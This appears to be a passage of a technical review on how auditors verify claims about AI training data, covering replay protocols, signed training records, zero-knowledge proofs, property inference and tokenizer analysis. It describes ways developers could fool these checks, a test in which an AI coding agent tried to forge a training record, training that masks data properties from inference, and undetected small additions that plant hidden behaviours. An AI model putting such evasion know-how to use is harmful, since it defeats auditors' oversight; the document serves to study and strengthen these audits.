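Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on language models. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training) on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. EleutherAI, which made these models, has published the exact order of their training data.

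On average, the memorization score for a segment peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it, then declined gradually. The pattern was clearer in larger models, and in some cases it was detectable with only 0.1% of the data. Near the end of training, it became hard to detect in the smallest Pythia model but was still clear in the largest.

The team then simulated developers who secretly skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a GPT-2 run. By testing 1% of the data, they could consistently distinguish even the 5% omissions from honest training across 20 random seeds. The bound was also tight for honest training of the two larger Pythia models, but not for the 70-million-parameter one. An honest developer of a small model might therefore look suspicious.

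These tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The auditor computes the loss for four samples, each equal to 1% of the data: the segment's records at the checkpoints before and after it, some validation records, and some records from the whole training set. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step, and 4 × 1% × 1/3 is about 1.3%. Retraining any segments takes additional computation.

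The skin-lesion classifier might not behave like a language model. Choi and colleagues say their tests may need adjusting for image models, which developers often train with many passes over less data. However, the effect persisted in a GPT-2 run with two passes over the same data.

### Unused data and hidden data

The memorization test suits the usual false coverage claim, in which a developer declares data it did not use. To appear to cover Swahili or dark skin, a developer has to put such records in the declared dataset, where the auditor can test them. The auditor can use a high λ to choose which segments to retrain, but it does not prove that anything is missing, because λ is only an upper bound.

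The test cannot reveal extra data that the developer hides. Suppose the developer used 100,000 dark-skin images among 500,000 declared ones, but also trained the model on 200,000 undeclared images of light skin. Dark-skin images would then make up 14% of the training data instead of the declared 20%. Every declared image would pass, and the auditor could not test the others without knowing what they were.

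Undeclared data can still leave a trace in the weights. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of a GPT-2 run, either 50% more web text or 5% more text from the software site GitHub. The memorization test showed no difference. But the weights changed by an unusually large amount during that segment, and retraining the segment gave a clearly different result.

If a developer adds data to every segment, no segment stands out, so the protocol also requires the auditor to retrain some randomly chosen segments. The team concedes that a modest addition to only a few segments would go undetected.

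### How many segments to retrain

To retrain a segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, runs the declared data through the declared program, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues define the error as the distance between the two results divided by the average distance they moved from the starting checkpoint. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance that allows for hardware noise.

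An auditor can calculate how many segments to retrain with the formula for finding a rare group in a random sample. If 5% of the segments are false and retraining always exposes a false one, retraining 59 random segments has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). In a run of 1,000 segments, that takes about 6% of the original training compute. The GPT-2 run had only 18 segments, so retraining a single one took nearly 6%. Spot checks therefore take little compute only if the developer saves checkpoints often.

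An auditor would need to retrain fewer than 59 segments to find the company's lie. The seed puts the declared images in random order, so the 40,000 unused ones would be spread across the whole run and make up about 8% of each segment. Every segment would be false, and retraining one or two might be enough. The auditor needs all 59 when a developer has falsified only a small part of the run.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested spot checks on three kinds of small network with up to 500,000 parameters. Checking ten segments should have let through at most 35% of runs that were 10% fabricated. In the experiments, 31% to 49% passed, depending on the type of network, largely because of luck in which segments were checked. The checks caught every run in which the team had corrupted at least 10% of the training examples, because the corrupted examples affected every segment.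 The team did not directly test training on undeclared data.

As with a random sample of the data, the developer must commit to the whole run before learning which segments the auditor will check. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the developer learns the choices one by one during training, it can safely fabricate the rest of the run after the last chosen segment. The auditor must also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the model on sale. Otherwise the developer could submit segments from an honest run and sell a different model.

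Retraining can be less precise for image models. In the *SciCheck* tests, hardware noise in the image classifiers forced some tolerances as high as 84% of the distance the weights moved in a segment, and one partly fabricated segment passed with an error of 58%. An auditor of the skin-lesion company should therefore insist on software settings that make results repeatable, even if they slow training.

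### What the protocol requires of the developer

The developer must plan for the audit by setting the seed before training and keeping checkpoints during it. If it did neither, an auditor who receives only the finished model has to rely on weaker evidence, such as membership inference.

Choi and colleagues also assume that the developer will show the auditor its training data, code and weights. They suggest running the tests on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar proposal for agreements between countries, in which a mutually trusted data centre would rerun parts of the training. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the disclosure, but they would require much more computation.

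The auditor needs hardware that can closely reproduce the developer's results, which may be too expensive if the developer uses specialised or proprietary chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead retrain a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together, until the training between checkpoints is short enough for the auditor to check.

The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own outputs. That data does not exist until training has started, so the developer cannot hash it in advance. A developer that receives its data in large batches can derive a new seed for each batch.

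Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristic and do not claim to have covered every attack. The tests cannot yet detect small additions, such as a few copyrighted works or the examples needed to plant a hidden behaviour. A developer might also combine several kinds of deception or misreport its settings to mask a change in the weights. These gaps matter more when a developer claims that a particular book is absent than when it makes a claim about 20% of a dataset.

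### Training Witnesses

A more recent system keeps a signed record of every training step, which makes hidden data much harder to conceal. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe software that runs alongside the training program and works like this:

1. Before each step, the software records a hash of the data batch and short summaries of the weights and of the other numbers that the program carries from step to step.
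2. After the step, it summarises the new weights and numbers.
3. A hash of these entries decides whether to replay the step. The developer cannot predict the decision.
4. If the step is chosen, the software repeats it with the declared data and program and compares the results.
5. The software signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can remove or alter a step unnoticed.

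Saving all the weights at every step would take too much time and space, so the software saves a sketch of them. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed random matrix, which turns each long row of numbers into a short one, and hashes the result. If the sketch of a row has ten numbers, any change that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least 11 weights in that row. This guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so the researchers also tested the sketch on real hardware. They tried to change a model's behaviour while keeping its sketch the same, but couldn't without badly damaging its normal performance.

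An auditor can search the finished record to check whether the developer used a certain passage (an inclusion query) or left it out (an exclusion query). The record contains hashes of short overlapping stretches of the training text, so the auditor hashes the passage and looks for a match. A missing match is evidence that the developer left the passage out only because the record covers every training step. Even then, the search would miss a paraphrase or translation, which would have different hashes.

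If the company divided its images into batches of 250, one pass through the data would take 2,000 steps. Each batch in the false record would contain about 20 images that the company had not used. If the auditor had a 1% chance of replaying each step, the chance of replaying none of the 2,000 would be less than one in 500 million. The company could avoid a mismatch by recording the images it used, but the auditor would then find that they were not the declared ones.

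Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of steps replayed, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that other research suggests could meaningfully corrupt a model. In their comparison, Liu and Sharma confirmed that the memorization test of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added data.

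The weakest point is the software that signs the records, because it runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to hide the signing keys, and assume that the developer cannot extract the code, imitate it or change it without invalidating the record. They had an AI coding agent try to forge a record for eight hours, and it failed, but they did not commission a full professional security audit. A company with skilled engineers and a strong motive might do better than the agent. The design also allows a cryptographic proof to replace the scrambled code, but this would be slower.

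Like the protocol of Choi and colleagues, the system does not verify what the developer did before the record began. If a developer starts from an existing model, the auditor has to inspect that model's weights for signs of undeclared training.

### Other replay schemes

Other researchers proposed replay schemes in 2026, mostly for customers who pay another company to train or adapt a model. The costs in the table are not directly comparable because some fall on the auditor and others on the developer.

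| Scheme | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | Auditor may see data, code and weights |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | Developer cannot break the signing software |
| Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG* | 4 billion | 14.3% more computation | Most of the checkers are honest |
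| *ReplayAudit* (2026) | 14 billion | 9% to 13% more time per step | Exactly repeatable training |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 times a full retraining | Auditor trains a reference model |

Su and colleagues deal with hardware noise by comparing gradients, the adjustments that training computes for the weights. They first measure how much gradients from honest training differ across several types of chip, then reject any replayed interval whose gradients differ by more than that. A committee checks random intervals, and a company that fails a check loses a deposit. The 14.3% overhead is for checking 5% of the run, in intervals of 2,000 steps, while training about 25 million of the model's parameters. The scheme does not keep the data private during a check.

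The team also simulated a provider that subtly altered training to change selected answers. The manipulation worked 86% of the time under a version of the memorization test, the same rate as with no check. A check based on the distance between weights stopped every attempt on a language model when intervals were one step long, but none when they were 2,000 steps long. Comparing gradients stopped every attempt at both lengths. These results are a reason to keep intervals short when auditors compare only weights, although such manipulation is much subtler than replacing 8% of a dataset.

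*ReplayAudit* makes training exactly repeatable, so the auditor needs no tolerance and can treat any difference as evidence of a false record or a fault. In tests on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, replay reproduced all 2,100 steps to the last bit.

The company Gensyn has gone further by publicly releasing a language model with its full training dataset, its code and every intermediate checkpoint, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes. Anyone can replay a single training step on one ordinary machine and get exactly the same result, so many independent auditors can divide the run among themselves. A developer that trains only on public text could do the same, but the skin-lesion company could not, because it would have to publish its patients' photographs.

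## Can cryptography prove a property of data that stay hidden?

A developer can prove how many records in a committed dataset carry a given label without revealing any of them, and this takes little computation. It can also prove that it trained a model on that dataset, but as of late 2026 the computation was practical only for small models or small additions to large ones. Neither proof requires the auditor to trust a chip maker, as using an enclave would, or reveals the data to the auditor, as replaying the training would.

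A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that it ran a computation correctly on hidden data while revealing only the result. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without showing one another their data.

### Proving a count

Suppose the hypothetical skin-lesion company labels each image 1 for dark skin or 0 for light skin. To commit to a label x, it picks a secret random number r and publishes

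C = g^x × h^r.

Here g and h are public numbers, and the arithmetic is modulo a very large prime. The random number r hides the label. The company cannot later claim a different label unless it can solve a problem thought to be too hard for today's computers.

Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, use commitments of this type for counting because they add up:

C₁ × C₂ = g^(x₁ + x₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂).

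The auditor multiplies all 500,000 commitments together. The company reveals only the total of its labels and the total of its random numbers, and the auditor checks that a commitment computed from these two totals equals the product.

A dishonest company could still commit to the label 40,001 for a single image, so it also has to prove that every label is 0 or 1. If a label is 0, then C = h^r, and the company can prove that it knows r without revealing it:

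1. The company picks a new random number k and sends h^k.
2. The auditor replies with a random number c.
3. The company sends s = k + c × r, and the auditor checks that h^s = h^k × C^c.

A company that did not know r could prepare an answer for one value of c, but not for a value picked at random afterwards. The answer does not reveal r, because k is secret. If the label is 1, the same steps work with C / g in place of C. To hide the label, the company runs both versions at once and chooses c for one of them itself. The two values of c must add up to the auditor's number.

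Each label takes only a few such calculations, so an ordinary computer should be able to prove the whole count in minutes. The proof would be valid and the total would be 100,000, because the company's labels add up to that, even though 44,000 of those images show light skin.

Biswas and Cormode also prevent a developer from blaming a false total on the noise added to it. In their method, the developer commits to a long list of secret coin tosses, then tosses public coins together with the auditor. Wherever a public coin lands heads, the matching secret result is reversed. The developer adds the final number of secret heads to the count, so neither side can bias the noise. With 262,144 coins and one image per patient, their formula gives an ε of just under 0.1, and the noise stays within about 500 images 95% of the time.

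### Counting across several owners

Secure multi-party computation is useful when several organisations hold the labels. Suppose the company's suppliers recorded every patient's skin type correctly but do not want to reveal how many dark-skinned patients each of them has. They can split every label between two servers, one run by the auditor and one by an independent organisation.

For each image, the supplier sends server A a random number from 0 to 999. It sends server B whatever number makes the two add up to the label, ignoring thousands. Here are five images:

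| Image | Label | Server A gets | Server B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 417 | 584 |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 918 |
| 3 | 0 | 905 | 95 |
| 4 | 1 | 633 | 368 |
| 5 | 0 | 250 | 750 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | 2 | 287 | 715 |

The servers publish only their totals, which add up to 1,002. Dropping the thousand leaves 2, so two of the five images show dark skin. Each server's own column looks like random numbers and reveals nothing about the labels. With a larger range of random numbers, the servers could add up all 500,000 labels in the same way and get 60,000.

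The two servers must be independent, because they could read every label if they pooled their columns. A dishonest server could add 40,000 to its total, and a dishonest supplier could split the number 7 instead of a label. Biswas and Cormode's multi-server version guards against both with commitments and proofs like those above.

### ZkAudit step by step

Multi-party computation can also train a model, but the servers have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, estimate that training an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating, might take up to five petabytes of communication and $450,000 in transfer fees. They built ZkAudit, which uses zero-knowledge proofs instead:

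1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training record.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which the developer uses the records.
3. For each batch of records, the developer proves that it ran the model and adjusted the weights as declared.
4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. The auditor sends an audit function, a program that takes the data and the weights as inputs.
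6. The developer runs the function on the committed data and weights, and publishes the answer with a proof.

Anyone can check one of the training proofs in about 10 milliseconds.

ZkAudit lets a developer prove that it trained a model on the committed dataset. If the skin-lesion company had added 40,000 dark-skin pictures to the committed dataset but trained on its original images, it could not produce the proofs in step 3. It also could not secretly train on another 200,000 images of light skin, because the proofs tie every change in the weights to committed records. But a developer may start from a public model that someone else trained, and the proofs do not cover that model's training data.

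Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the weights and all the calculations. This can spoil training, which depends on many tiny adjustments. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues improved the accuracy of the networks they tested by up to 11.3 percentage points by rounding to the nearest value instead of always rounding down. On a dataset with 15,557 training photographs of 23 skin diseases, a classifier trained with rounded arithmetic reached 38.5% accuracy, compared with 39.0% for ordinary training.

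The team estimated costs from the price of rented computers:

| What the developer proves | Cost |
|---|---|
| Where an item ranks in a film recommender, from 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| A demographic summary of 1,020 training images | $108 |
| Training a small model to within 1% of its usual accuracy | From $282 |
| The effect of a change to the recommender, which requires training it twice | $8,456 |

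The two lowest figures cover only the audit function in steps 5 and 6. They exclude the proof of training, which an auditor also needs in order to establish which data produced the model.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture (the number, type and arrangement of its layers), which some developers regard as a trade secret. It also does not detect manipulated data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say a complete audit needs separate evidence that the data are valid and that the developer prepared them correctly.

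### An audit function for the skin-lesion claim

Because the company's own labels are wrong, the audit function should run a skin-tone classifier like the one in the enclave example (90% sensitivity, 95% specificity) on each committed image. The auditor would again keep the classifier secret until the company had committed to its images, and would correct the result for the classifier's errors.

ZkAudit's demographic summary cost about 10.6 cents an image. At that price, checking all 500,000 images would cost about $53,000, and checking a random sample of 4,000 would cost about $420. If the auditor knew the classifier's error rates, the sample would give the true share to within about 1.3 percentage points.

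Auditors can ask about combinations of attributes too. *PoneglyphDB* (2024) describes a system that answers queries in SQL, the standard database language, on a committed private database and proves the answers correct. The auditor could ask how many images show melanoma on the palms or soles of dark-skinned patients, and how many hospitals supplied them. But exact answers about such small groups could expose individual patients.

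### Why training is so much harder to prove

A program that counts labels performs one addition per image. Even a small image classifier performs hundreds of millions of multiplications to process one image, and more to work out how to adjust its weights. Training repeats this for every image in every pass through the data.

Proving a multiplication also takes far more computation than doing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are built for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The developer must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The work fits on one processor only because the program handles one layer at a time.

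ZkAudit needed between 47.5 and 328 seconds to prove a training step on one image, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. At the team's price of $1.286 an hour, the skin-lesion company would pay between $8,500 and $59,000 to prove each pass through its 500,000 images. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expected that merging repeated proofs would cut costs at least tenfold, but had not yet built this.

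Later systems handle much larger models by proving less of the training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a type of fine-tuning in which the developer trains a small adapter and leaves the original model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also proves the training of adapters. The table also includes Kaizen, a 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, with the resource requirements reported in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

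| System | Parameters in the model | What the developer trains | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million | The network itself | 882 seconds per step |
| ZkAudit | 3.5 million | Chosen layers of the network | 47.5 to 328 seconds per image |
| *VeriLoRA* | 3 to 13 billion | An adapter | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | Not reported | An adapter | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |

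Proving a training step with *VeriLoRA* takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a month of training would take more than 80 years to prove on the same hardware. None of the systems that Xia and colleagues listed in November 2026 proves the full training of a large language model. Training is easier to prove for simpler kinds of model. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes proofs of training for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

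### Fine-tuning tied to provenance records

Akgül and colleagues connect the proof of training to an approved description of the data. Before training, the developer publishes a Merkle root of the dataset and the hash of a manifest that lists the data sources, licences, filters and training settings. Each record carries tags for its source, licence and group. At every step, the developer proves that it took the records from the committed dataset and updated the adapter according to the manifest. A program then merges these proofs into one file of about 4 megabytes, which an auditor can check in under 200 milliseconds.

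The proof can also enforce an upper limit for each group, such as a cap on medical texts in each pass through the data. A coverage claim, however, usually promises a minimum. If the skin-lesion company tagged every image as light or dark, it could prove that at least 20% were dark by limiting light images to 80%. But the limits apply to uses of records, so an image used twice counts twice. The company could meet its quota by repeating scarce images, so the auditor would need a separate count of distinct ones.

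In the team's tests, no training run exceeded its quotas. Keeping the developer's choice of records secret added 6.4% to proving time, and an attacker who tried to infer from the proofs which records the developer had used did no better than chance. These results apply only to the adapter, so a proof that 20% of the fine-tuning texts were Swahili would not show whether the original model had learned from very little Swahili.

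### A proof about the finished model

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training by proving how well the finished model performs. Despite its full title, which promises a "proof of training", zkLLMPoT works like an exam:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average loss, and the range of results that will count as a pass.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
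3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer runs the committed model on them and publishes the result with a proof.

The developer must commit to the weights before seeing the test texts, so it cannot tune the model to them. The auditor never sees the weights. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took, because the developer proves only one run of the model on the test texts.

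For a text of 512 tokens, generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. The developer must also commit to the weights once, which took 138 to 206 seconds for the four smaller models. The proving times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, run on artificial numbers in the same dimensions as real models, so a complete proof for a working model could take longer.

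Such a proof does not establish what data a model was trained on, because many different datasets can produce the same result. Suppose a developer claims that 5% of its training text was in Swahili, and the auditor finds that the model predicts new Swahili texts well. The developer might instead have used 2% and repeated it, or built on another company's multilingual model. Liang and colleagues say their proof does not cover the training process or the private training data, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

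The method suits a regulator that cares more about performance than about data. The auditor can have the developer prove the difference in a model's loss between two groups of texts, such as Swahili and English. A similar proof for the skin-lesion classifier could show how accurate it is on dark-skin photographs chosen by the auditor, but a good score would not show whether such photographs made up 12% or 20% of the training data.

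The developer could also prove a good result for one model and sell another. To rule this out, it can prove that individual answers came from the committed model. Xia and colleagues cite one company that reports doing this for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second, which is fast enough for some services.

### Labels, collection and the choice of property

A proof about labels doesn't show that the labels are correct. The auditor can reduce its dependence on the company by having the clinics sign each patient's skin type when they take the photograph. The audit function would then count only hidden records with a valid clinic signature for types IV to VI. The company's labelling software could no longer inflate the total, although a clinic could still make a mistake or lie.

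Cryptography cannot show that someone collected the data honestly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that prove a program fetched a page from a particular website. For example, such a tool can confirm which site a weather report came from, but not whether the report is accurate. These tools would still make a developer's own log of scraped pages more credible.

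Finally, a proof can be correct even if the number it proves is misleading, as it would be if the audit function counted Fitzpatrick type III as dark skin. Independent experts should therefore read the function before the developer runs it. They should also check that it counts combinations of attributes, because separate proofs about skin tone and body site would not reveal a lack of dark-skinned palms and soles.

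## What does a finished model reveal about the makeup of its training data?

An auditor can estimate what the training data contained from the statistical traces that training leaves in a model's weights and outputs. This works even if the developer kept none of the records needed to replay or prove the training. The estimates are usually rough. They can often distinguish very different datasets but would probably miss a difference as small as 12% versus 20%. For language models, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, allows much more precise estimates. However, these describe the text the developer used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text it used to train the model.

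### Property inference

Property inference means estimating a statistic of the training data, such as the share of women, from the trained model. Researchers first studied it as an attack on confidentiality, since a rival could use it to learn about a company's customers. An auditor can use the same technique with the developer's consent. To test the invented skin-lesion company's 20% claim, the auditor would work like this:

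1. The auditor collects its own skin-lesion images and labels their skin tones carefully.
2. From these it draws many training sets with known shares of dark skin, such as 10%, 20% and 30%.
3. It trains a classifier on each set, copying the design of the company's model. Researchers call these copies shadow models.
4. It trains another program to tell from the shadow models' weights which of them had 20% dark-skin images.
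5. It runs that program on the company's weights.

The share of dark skin in the training data slightly affects a model's weights. No single weight records that share, but a program can learn the pattern across the weights from hundreds of example models. The program has to ignore the order of the neurons within a layer, because swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change how the model behaves.

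*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) turned this technique into an audit. The audit used only the first layer's weights, which earlier research had found the most informative. The team tested it on models that estimated patients' ages from hand X-rays and models that predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. They set the audit to accept 5% of false claims, then counted how many true claims it accepted.

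| Claimed share | Women in hand X-rays | Women in census data | White people in census data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not tested | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 96% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 53% | 13% | 10% |
| 60% | 39% | 15% | 13% |
| 80% | 95% | 59% | 65% |
| 100% | Not tested | 100% | 100% |

The test worked best on lopsided data, because models trained on more balanced data had much more similar weights. The auditor would reject 87 out of 100 census models whose developers truthfully claimed that their training data was 50% women. The team also tested models that sorted scientific papers by subject, using claims about the average number of citation links per paper. When those claims were true, the test accepted between 24% and 100% of the models, depending on the claimed number.

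The program often failed to recognise an exact share, so for most of these results the team let it accept any share within ten percentage points of the claim. The exceptions were census claims of 0% and 100%. An auditor checking the skin-lesion company's claim of 20% would therefore accept it even if the model had been trained on 12%. The 5% false-acceptance rate is also an average over all the wrong shares in the test, so the rate for a share just outside the margin could be higher.

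The auditor also needs its own data from the same population as the developer's. Such data would be hard to find for skin lesions, since so few public datasets record skin type. Computing power was a smaller problem in the study. Training 1,000 shadow models took 50 to 173 minutes on one graphics processor, but these were small networks, and copies of a classifier trained on 500,000 images would take far longer to train.

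### Altered weights and the cryptographic fallback

A dishonest developer can fool the test with small changes to the weights that leave the model almost as accurate. The original test accepted every altered X-ray model when the developer falsely claimed that 20% of the patients in the training data were women. Duddu and colleagues then added altered models to the examples used to train the test, and the hardened test accepted none of the altered models at that claimed share. The defence helped less with other claims. The hardened test still accepted 25% of altered X-ray models at a claimed 60%, and up to 35% of altered census models. It also accepted only 26% of the X-ray models for which a 60% claim was true, down from 39%.

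The team therefore added a cryptographic check for doubtful cases. The developer splits its data and starting weights between two independent servers by secret sharing, and the servers count the group and retrain the model together. Checking each model took 1,081 to 2,110 seconds, and the servers exchanged 229 to 1,438 gigabytes. Almost all of that was for training, since the count needed only about 0.01 gigabytes. The networks were tiny by current standards; the census model had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons.

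The hybrid scheme saves money by using the cryptographic check on only some developers, and the auditor can choose between two versions.

In the first version, the auditor keeps the false acceptance rate at 5% and lets rejected developers appeal to the cryptographic check, where an honest developer would win. With the hardened test on hand X-rays, about three in 100 honest developers claiming 20% would have to appeal, compared with 74 in 100 claiming 60%.

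In the second version, the auditor keeps the false rejection rate at 5%, allows no appeals, and runs the cryptographic check on a random selection of the developers it accepted. These spot checks matter because the first test may let most false claims through. On census data with a claimed 50% women, the hardened test rejected only 18% of false claims. If ten of 100 accepted developers had made false claims, spot checks on 30 would catch three of the ten on average.

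An appeal could reverse a correct decision in the skin-lesion case. The company's labelling mistakes do not affect the first test, because the auditor trains its shadow models on its own labels. But the cryptographic check counts the company's labels, so it would confirm the false 20%.

### When the auditor has only a paid interface

Customers who buy a model as an online service usually cannot see its weights. *Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS* (Xu, 2023) considers companies that sell models trained on custom datasets, which the customer never sees. The seller could charge for a diverse dataset without building one, and the model's accuracy might not reveal this.

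Xu and two co-authors designed an inspection that needs only a customer's access. The inspector takes a random sample of possible data origins, which are the people or organisations that produced the data or whom the data describe, and measures the diversity and fairness of the data from each. The inspector then uses shadow models to help work out which of these origins the seller used, and estimates the diversity and fairness of the whole dataset from the measurements for those origins. For the skin-lesion company, the origins could be hospitals.

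The method performed well in experiments on a language task. But it assumes that the inspector can sample from the same population as the seller, which Xu acknowledges may be hard in practice. If the skin-lesion company got its images from private clinics that the inspector didn't know about, the estimate would leave out those images.

### Counting what a language model writes

A model that generates text allows a simpler test, because its output tends to resemble its training data. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned three language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on doctor-patient conversations. They varied the data so that 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. They then prompted each model with typical openings for such conversations, generated 2,000 texts per prompt, and had another AI model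 label the patient's sex in each text.

The average error was between 0.6 and 5.6 percentage points for models fine-tuned to continue whole conversations, and between 1.5 and 47 points for those fine-tuned only to write the doctors' answers. The latter had learned less about patients' sex, because it appears mainly in what the patients write. Before fine-tuning, the same models had produced 63% to 68% female patients, and this tendency seems to have distorted the estimates most when the true share was 30%.

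A second method was more accurate on the models that had learned only the answers. The team trained shadow models on data with known shares of women and compared how often the models' outputs included words such as "female" and "ovaries". Average errors fell to between 7 and 22 points.

Some subjects are harder to measure because a model avoids them. Childbirth came up in 10.6% of the conversations, but estimates of that share were off by 4.6 to 8 percentage points. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the models reluctant to write about it.

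A developer can also change the apparent share on purpose. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team gave fine-tuned models extra training that pushed their output towards 50% women. For models that had learned whole conversations, the counting method's average error rose from 3.5 points to between 13.6 and 17.4, worse than the 13 points from always guessing 50%. The quality of the models' medical answers hardly changed. The extra training was meant to protect confidential data, but the researchers acknowledge that it could hide demographic biases that ought to be public.

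The word-frequency method was harder to fool, with its error rising only from 3.3 points to between 6.9 and 8.2. An auditor should therefore use both methods and be suspicious if they disagree. Neither method would help with the skin-lesion classifier, because it produces diagnoses instead of new images.

### How a tokenizer reflects its text

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, which in English text are single characters. It counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a large body of text and merges the most common pair into a new token. It repeats this, usually tens of thousands of times. An early merge might join "t" and "h", and a later one "th" and "e". Developers often publish the list of merges, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

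Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that the order of the merges depends on the mix of languages in the text. Suppose a developer says that 5% of its text is in Swahili and the rest is in English. An auditor counts three letter pairs in its own samples of each language (the figures here are invented):

| Pair | Times per 100,000 characters of English | Times per 100,000 characters of Swahili |
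|---|---|---|
| xt | 20 | 0 |
| kw | 0 | 980 |
| bt | 10 | 0 |

The tokenizer's list has "xt" first, then "kw", then "bt". If s is the share of Swahili, "xt" must have been at least as common as "kw" in the mixed text:

20 × (1 − s) ≥ 980 × s, so s ≤ 2%.

And "kw" must have been at least as common as "bt":

980 × s ≥ 10 × (1 − s), so s ≥ 1%, approximately.

The share of Swahili was therefore between 1% and 2%. At 5%, "kw" would have appeared 49 times per 100,000 characters and "xt" 19 times, so "kw" would have come first.

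With n languages, the auditor writes one such inequality for each merge m and every other pair p that was available at that step:

α₁c₁(m) + … + αₙcₙ(m) ≥ α₁c₁(p) + … + αₙcₙ(p).

Here αᵢ is the unknown share of language i, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in that language after the earlier merges. A linear program, a standard method for problems with many such inequalities, then finds the shares. The auditor's samples are not the developer's actual text, so some inequalities will contradict each other. The program therefore finds the shares that make the total violation as small as possible.

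In controlled tests, Hayase and colleagues built 100 tokenizers from known mixtures of ten languages. Their estimates of each language's share were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 points for random guessing. Different kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, were harder to tell apart, with a typical error of about 1.4 points. Accuracy also fell when the auditor's samples were a different kind of text from the developer's. The error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points when the team counted pairs in Wikipedia articles for tokenizers built on general web text.

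### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

The team then applied the method to tokenizers that companies had published by 2024.

| Tokenizer | Estimated share of non-English text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Under 1% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 3.2% |
| Claude 1 and 2 (Anthropic) | 3.7% |
| Gemma (Google) | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 39.0% |
| Mistral NeMo (Mistral) | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 (Meta), added merges only | 48.5% |

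Computer code made up an estimated 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 58% for Claude's. For GPT-4o, 68 languages each had a share of at least 0.1%, and the largest after English was French, with 2.9%. Some of the estimates agree with what the developers had disclosed. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, and the five languages that Mistral said its earlier models handled were the top five in their tokenizer. The method requires the tokenizer's list of merges, which Anthropic did not publish for Claude 3.

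### Why the tokenizer's text may not be the training text

A developer can build a tokenizer on one body of text and train the model on another. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta did this with the first Llama model. They estimated that books made up 23% of the text used to build the tokenizer, whereas Meta had reported that books made up 4.5% of the model's training data.

Developers also reuse tokenizers, and copied merges contain no information about the new model's data. OpenAI used GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, and Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's. A developer that wanted to appear multilingual could build a tokenizer on a balanced sample of a few gigabytes, then train the model mostly on English.

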